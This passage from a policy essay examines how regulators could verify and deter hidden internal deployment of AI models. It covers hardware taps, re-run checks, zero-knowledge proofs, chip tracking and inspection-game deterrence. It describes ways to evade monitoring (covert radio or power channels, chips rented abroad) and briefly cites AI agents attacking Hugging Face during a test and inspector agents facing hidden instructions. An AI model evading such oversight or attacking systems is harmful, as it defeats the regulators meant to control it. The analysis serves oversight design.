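His paper lists some rules that the two countries might agree on. One would require an AI system to be on an approved list before deployment, "including internal-only deployment", and the system might have to pass a standard set of tests to get on the list. Another would require developers to give at least one independent body a hash of every saved version of a model, during and after training. Together, these rules would give the verifier an inventory before internal use began, which none of the existing laws provides.

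To see how the system would enforce the first rule, suppose an engineer at a developer asks an internal model to write some code. The request travels by optical fibre to a group of a few hundred AI chips, and the answer returns the same way. A network tap on that fibre copies all the traffic, hashes it in small pieces, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the traffic and a list of what each piece contains.

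Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer must bring the matching traffic into an isolated room in its own data centre. The room contains at least three small sets of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set checks the traffic against the hashes, re-runs the model and looks up that model on the approved list. A result leaves the room only if all three sets agree, and it normally contains little more than the hashes and a pass.

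If the engineer had used an unapproved model, the developer would have three bad options. It could admit which model produced the answer, revealing that it had broken the rule. It could name an approved model, but the re-run would produce a different answer. Or it could claim to have lost the traffic, which counts as failing the check.

Each side also needs protection from the other's equipment. The verifier's tap might leak secrets, so the developer gets a copy of everything it sends and recalculates the hashes. The developer's equipment then retransmits the signal, which removes any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself. The verifier gets a copy of the retransmitted signal to check that the developer hasn't altered it. The copies come from glass fibre splitters, which both sides can inspect because they contain no electronics.

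### Ways around the taps

The taps sit on the links that carry requests and answers into and out of each group of chips. Links between chips inside a group carry far more data, so tapping them is expensive and difficult. Leaving them untapped is acceptable for a model answering questions, because the questions and answers have to cross the group's boundary. For a large training run, the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or build much faster taps.

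A developer could also try to get answers out without using the fibre, such as by radio or by varying the electricity a server draws. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to hold such hidden channels below a few thousand bits per second, but not to eliminate them. At 17 bits per token, a channel of 1,000 bits per second could carry the output of about one agent writing 50 tokens a second. Even a channel this slow could leak research conclusions, because they can be short. Agents that worked secretly for a month could send out a 4,000-token summary in 68 seconds. Verifiers would therefore have to find the computing the agents used rather than intercept the summary.

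False alarms are another difficulty. A re-run might fail because the developer cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software has a fault. If one honest segment in 10,000 failed to match and the verifier checked 10,000 a day, it would get about one false alarm a day. Ignoring these alarms would let cheats pass off violations as errors, while treating each one as a violation would destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants long testing to find the normal error rate, and an agreed procedure for investigating each failure in increasing detail, though he leaves the design of that procedure to others.

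The approval rule also has a gap because it does not define deployment. A developer has to test a model before anyone can approve it, yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The taps would record tests and ordinary use alike, so the verifier could at least see if a supposed test had lasted three months.

### Proofs without a shared computer room

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated room. They prove mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly, while revealing nothing about the private data used. A developer could prove that a committed model produced a certain answer without giving the verifier's computers access to the weights.

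These proofs require a lot of computing. In the best example Cankaya cites, proving one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 108 proofs a day. Proofs at this speed could already be useful, because random sampling needs few checks. He imagines a developer with 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day. If it used 100 of those chips for proofs and every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

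But 0.028% of 17 billion is almost 4.8 million requests a day. The result would be good evidence against the developer systematically substituting one model for another, but poor evidence against a small team using a secret model. Existing proofs also do not easily reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips, and most reveal the model's architecture, which developers guard closely.

### Hidden chips, purposes and human review

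Attestation covers only chips in the scheme. Even if every chip in its declared data centres signed accurate statements, a developer could run a secret model on older chips without the right features, on a rented cluster abroad, or at an undeclared site, like those Iraq used for nuclear work.

A record of the computation also doesn't establish its purpose. If an agent writes a program that sorts training data, the program might be for a customer, a safety study or the next frontier model. The verifier could read the text of the request, and Cankaya suggests having AI "inspector agents" read it inside the isolated room so that no human outsider sees it. The agents would have to judge ambiguous cases and resist instructions hidden in the text to mislead them. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had trouble with AI analysts even when nobody was trying to fool the analysts.

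Attestation can help verify some controls. If a developer promises that a particular monitoring model checks every internal agent, a verifier could use signed logs to check whether that model ran each time. The logs would not show whether anyone acted on what the model found, which was the weak point at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

Logs are also limited evidence of whether human approval was careful. A log can show that an engineer approved an agent's request four seconds after receiving it, which is suspicious, but an engineer who took ten minutes may have read the request carefully or been away from their desk. An agent's permissions are also largely handled by ordinary servers and account systems, which AI chips don't record. Verifying use and controls would therefore still require people with access to the company's other records and its staff.

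### Cost, time and prototypes

Cankaya wants verification equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 a chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion, so the equipment would have to cost under $300 million and ideally under $30 million. He also wants developers to be able to install it within weeks or months. These are design goals, and no one has built the whole system, so its actual cost is unknown.

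Several parts of a verification system already exist separately. Companies sell network taps, and Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. Researchers have built a network switch that removes hidden messages from traffic at high speed, although a treaty would probably need a simpler version that nobody could reprogram. The engineering firm Amodo Design is working on taps for AI data centres and has run a first experiment on filling a machine's memory to prove that nothing else is there. Two other researchers have built an inspector agent that uses power and memory readings to tell training from inference.

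The amount of equipment needed could be a problem. According to Baker and colleagues, precise measurements might need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

Little money has gone into this research. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of tamper-resistant monitoring devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. They also found that most of the problems they identified were getting little or no attention. A regulator that wanted attested logs in 2028 would have to start paying for prototypes now. The cheapest first step would be a pilot on one cluster, with a willing developer and its cloud company, using the chips' existing security features.

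### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have focused more on where AI chips are than on what they run. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The bill cleared a House committee in March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that year's defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

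The most detailed public text of the measure is an amendment that a Michigan congressman offered in June (Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that companies send abroad. Acceptable mechanisms include regular inspections, statements from a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, and "ping" location checks, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

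The industry has disagreed about whether this is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster has nothing in writing. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since decided to require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to install its location-tracking software. This suggests tracking is feasible, at least with cooperative customers.

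Huizenga's bill would do almost nothing directly to verify internal deployment. Pinging a chip would show which country it was in, but not which model it was running. The bill does not direct the Commerce Department to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, where American developers do much of their work. It also does not direct the department to require any mechanism that could limit what a chip does, or physical changes to chips for location checks.

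The bill could still help with chips outside the scheme. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. If a developer secretly rented a large cluster abroad, that record might reveal it, provided the cloud company named its real customer. The department would also have to study stronger mechanisms and how easily people could tamper with them. It would first report to Congress within two years of the bill becoming law, then annually for three years. Congress could use those studies if it later decided to require signed records of what AI chips run, at home as well as abroad.

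## Detection and deterrence

Even with signed records from AI chips, a developer would have some chance of hiding a model. How much that matters depends on whether a regulator wants to find a hidden model before it does harm or to deter developers from hiding one. Deterrence usually requires a much lower chance of discovery, because a regulator that finds a model too late to prevent harm can still punish the company that hid it.

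### How quickly a regulator has to find a model

Suppose a hidden model could do serious harm 30 days after its developer starts using it, and the regulator wants a 90% chance of finding it before then. If the chance of discovery is the same every day and independent of other days, it has to be about 7.4%, since 1 − 0.926^30 ≈ 90%. A regulator that wanted only a 20% chance of discovery within a year would need about 0.06% a day, less than a hundredth as much.

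To deter violations, a regulator could rely on occasional random audits, reports from employees, and rules that make developers keep their records for years. Evidence found years later can still support a penalty. For deterrence to work, developers must believe they could be caught and expect to be penalized if they are.

Timely detection requires the regulator to continuously watch every place where a model could run. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, and want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For example, a finding that a developer had declared every model might lapse when the developer opened a new cluster.

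### When hiding a model is a bad bet

The standard reasoning about deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay by a Chicago economist that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more benefit from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. For a company that cares only about its average financial result, this means that hiding a model is a bad bet when

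p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the company has to pay for hiding the model, F is how much it then pays, and G is what it gains by hiding the model instead of declaring it.

If a company has a 20% chance of paying California's maximum fine of $1 million, its expected penalty is $200,000. A company with an annual turnover of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fine would barely matter even if discovery were certain. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for the same company. A 20% chance of paying that makes the expected penalty $300 million, which should deter the company from hiding a model unless it expects to gain more.

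A company could also lose customers, government contracts and staff. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, write that damage to reputation can be a powerful deterrent for public companies, although their review did not test this. Nobody knows how much an AI developer would lose, so the $2 billion added to the European fine in the last column of the table is an assumption.

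| Gain from hiding the model | Chance needed with a $1 million fine | Chance needed with a $1.5 billion fine | Chance needed with $2 billion of other losses as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| $100 million | Even certainty is not enough | 7% | 3% |
| $500 million | Even certainty is not enough | 33% | 14% |
| $2 billion | Even certainty is not enough | Even certainty is not enough | 57% |

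A regulator can also reduce G, the gain from hiding a model. This gain is usually much less than the model's full value, because the developer could often declare the model and use it anyway. There is little to gain from hiding a model if declaring it only means filing a short confidential form, but the gain could be enormous if declaring it means waiting three months for approval. Strict approval rules therefore need much better detection than simple registration does.

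Discovery alone does not guarantee a penalty. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological evidence, explains that the chance of punishment combines several chances, such as those of arrest and then conviction. If a regulator had a 50% chance of discovering a hidden model, a 60% chance of proving the violation and a 70% chance of securing the full fine, the overall chance of punishment, p, would be only 21%. Baker and colleagues suggest improving the odds after discovery by making refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. A regulator could then penalise a company for withholding its logs without first proving what was in them.

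Becker's model also implies that if offenders care only about p × F, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. A 2% chance of a $15 billion fine has the same expected cost as a 20% chance of a $1.5 billion fine. But the regulator would then find one hidden model in 50 instead of one in five, so it would stop fewer of the models that companies hid despite the threat of a fine.

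### Combining several ways of finding out

A developer that hides a model has to worry about employees, inspectors and computing records at the same time. Suppose that within a year there is a 30% chance of an employee's report exposing the model, a 20% chance of an inspection doing so and a 10% chance of the computing records doing so. If these chances are independent, the total is:

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 50%

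If discovery always led to the $1.5 billion fine, the expected penalty would be about $744 million with all three methods and $450 million with employees' reports alone. Three fairly weak methods can therefore deter much more together than the best of them can alone.

But the chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because a small, loyal team that kept its model off the official logs would be harder to detect with all three methods. Suppose all three fail completely in half of cases and are twice as likely to succeed in the other half. Each method's average chance of success is the same as before, but the combined chance of detection falls to about 40%.

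A developer may also be able to choose how it hides a model. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will pick the route with the lowest chance of discovery, so that route determines how well the whole system works. If a developer faces a 50% chance of discovery in its declared data centres but only a 10% chance on chips it rents abroad, it will rent chips abroad. More inspections at the declared sites would then not make discovery more likely. This rule ignores the possibility that a developer splits the work between both routes, keeping each part small enough to escape notice.

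False alarms weaken detection by using up inspectors' time. Suppose automated checks cover 10,000 computing jobs a month, five of which involve hidden models. The checks flag 90% of the hidden jobs and wrongly flag 1% of the others. Inspectors get about 104 alerts, of which only four or five are real. If each alert takes two working days to investigate, five inspectors can handle about 50 a month, so a hidden job's chance of discovery falls from 90% to about 43%.

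A second automated test could greatly reduce false alarms. If it ran on every flagged job, had the same error rates as the first test and made its mistakes independently, about five alerts would remain, four of them real. The two tests together would catch only 81% of the hidden jobs, but the inspectors would have time to investigate every alert. A small inspectorate can gain more from reducing false alarms than from making the first test more sensitive.

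### Inspections that a developer cannot predict

Since the early years of arms control, mathematicians have studied how to make the most of a few inspections. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how an inspector should spread a limited number of visits over a fixed period. Researchers now call these problems inspection games. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey later applications to auditing and environmental surveillance, and treat inspection as an extension of statistical testing. Unlike in ordinary statistics, the inspected party can study the inspector's method and adapt to it.

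*On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes a basic game between a customs inspector and a smuggler. If the smuggler has to act on one of n days and the inspector picks k of those days at random, the chance of an inspection on the day the smuggler acts is k/n. If a developer wants to run a hidden model for one week in a year with four random inspections, the chance that an inspection falls in that week is 4/52, or about 8%. If the developer knew the four dates in advance, the chance would be zero. Random dates therefore improve detection without extra inspectors.

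But picking dates at random isn't the best method if the developer can wait, because the developer sees each inspection happen and can safely do as it likes once the inspector has used them all. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for this problem. The table applies it to the smallest case, with two months, one inspection and a developer that wants to run a hidden model for one month. The developer gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if inspectors catch it.

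| Inspection schedule | What the developer does | Its average gain |
|---|---|---|
| A date it knows in advance | Uses the other month | 1 |
| One coin toss to choose the month | Waits, and uses the second month only if the inspection has already happened | 1/2 |
| First month with a chance of 1/3, otherwise the second | Gains the same by acting at once or by waiting | 1/3 |
| A separate coin toss every month | Gains nothing on average, whatever it does | 0 |

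The third schedule is the best possible for an inspector with exactly one visit. If the developer acts at once, it gains 1 with probability 2/3 and loses 1 with probability 1/3, for an average gain of 1/3. If it waits, it can act safely only when the inspection comes early, so its average gain is also 1/3.

The fourth schedule does better with the same average number of visits, but the inspectorate must be able to make two visits in some periods and none in others. A regulator should therefore avoid telling developers that it will visit a fixed number of times a year, because after the last visit they would know that no more were coming that year.

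Von Stengel also shows that the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many earlier violations went undetected, so a regulator can follow it without knowing what happened between visits. Von Stengel further shows that if the inspector commits in advance to the best random schedule, the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. A regulator could therefore publish the odds of an inspection while keeping the dates secret.

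These results assume that inspectors who arrive during a violation always notice it. If they missed it half the time, the developer's average gain under the fourth schedule would rise from zero to 1/2. Inspectors who visit unpredictably but only read the developer's own list of models would miss a violation almost every time.

A small inspectorate also has to divide its staff between developers. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study motivated by the IAEA's work, concludes that the best division depends on how detection improves with effort. Suppose six inspectors would have a 60% chance of finding a hidden model at one developer, but three would have only a 10% chance. With two developers to watch, the regulator should send all six to one of them at random, which gives each developer a 30% risk of discovery. If three inspectors would have a 40% chance, it should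 split the team. Keeping inspectors together is probably better for checks that require a complete team, such as tracing jobs through a large cluster.

### Is certainty more important than severity?

Criminologists have long found that the chance of punishment deters people more than its harshness does. In *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice called the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment." Nagin draws the same distinction, and bases his view of prison sentences mainly on five studies that he finds convincing:

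- In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue court fines.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. It reduced their arrests by about 20%, but probably cost far more than it saved.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
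- In Florida, offending hardly fell when young people turned 18 and became subject to much harsher adult courts.
- A national survey found that young men believed their risk of jail rose at the age of adulthood, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Nagin concludes that making a long sentence longer deters little crime, while a short but likely punishment can deter a lot. He also stresses that getting caught must have unpleasant consequences. This matters for AI companies, whose potential fines in California are tiny. Raising a maximum fine from $1 million to $1.5 billion is more like introducing a punishment than adding five years to a 20-year sentence, so Nagin's evidence does not suggest it would be pointless.

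The speed of punishment may matter too. A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks it second, after certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin is more cautious because few researchers have studied it, and some people would rather get a prison sentence over with. The second reason does not apply to fines, which are cheaper to pay later. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $1.5 billion fine paid after five years of litigation is equivalent to paying about $930 million today.

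Most of this evidence concerns individuals, many of them young or poor, and it may not apply well to companies. Becker shows that in his model, people who respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity must like taking risks. A cautious company with much to lose might respond more to the size of a fine. Companies can also calculate their chances of being caught more carefully than a teenager can. But a manager who hides a model may earn a promotion or bonus while shareholders pay the fine.

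Direct evidence about companies is weaker. Simpson and colleagues found few significant effects of punishment in their 2014 review, and the less rigorous studies tended to report stronger effects. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies and found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single approach that significantly deterred companies, although the results were inconsistent. Combinations of approaches had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues suggest combining regular inspections with some cooperation or education.

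These studies support combining inspections with penalties and other measures, but they do not establish that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity for companies. They cover a wide range of corporate crimes, and none of their findings concerns a company hiding an AI model.

### Where deterrence fails

A hidden model could conceivably cause far more damage than its developer could pay for, since a company can pay no more than it is worth. One response is to penalise the concealment itself, which begins before any harm, so that a company has something to lose even if the model never misbehaves. This makes a catastrophe less likely, but some developers will still take the chance, and penalties cannot undo a catastrophe. For the most dangerous models, regulators therefore also need fast detection or a rule that requires approval before use.

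A developer might also expect a reward so large that no fine would deter it. Suppose it believes that six months of secret research would give it a 10% chance of a lead worth $500 billion. Its expected gain is $50 billion, so a $1.5 billion fine would not deter it even if discovery were certain. If the regulator could also confiscate the whole gain, the developer would still gain on average unless p was above about 97%. A developer that expected its lead to put it beyond the government's reach might ignore the penalty.

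These beliefs could easily be wrong, since a company with close rivals has little reason to expect a lasting lead. But a regulator cannot rely on every developer being realistic. The best response is to find the project early and have the legal power to stop it before it produces the lead. Stix and colleagues worried about this same hidden-power scenario in 2025, and it calls for timely detection more than larger fines.

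Staff can break the rules without their managers knowing. An engineer who keeps an old model running to finish an experiment may never think about the company's turnover. Penalties for individuals could help, and the criminological evidence applies more directly to individuals than to companies. Holding the company responsible as well gives its managers a reason to check what their staff are doing.

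If the penalty is the same whether or not a company confesses, managers who discover a model they had missed may decide to keep quiet. With a 20% chance of discovery and a $1.5 billion fine, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $300 million, so confessing has to cost less than that. A regulator could promise a much smaller fine to companies that promptly report a missed model, and keep the full fine for those that knew and said nothing.

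A developer cannot report something it has not noticed, and the Medicare break-in went unnoticed for its first 54 days. Fines for late reporting can discourage a company from looking for problems. Legislators could instead require a minimum standard of monitoring and penalise companies that fall below it, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Inspectors could test a developer's monitoring by running a harmless unregistered model on its cluster, with only a few senior staff aware of the test, and timing how long the company takes to find it.
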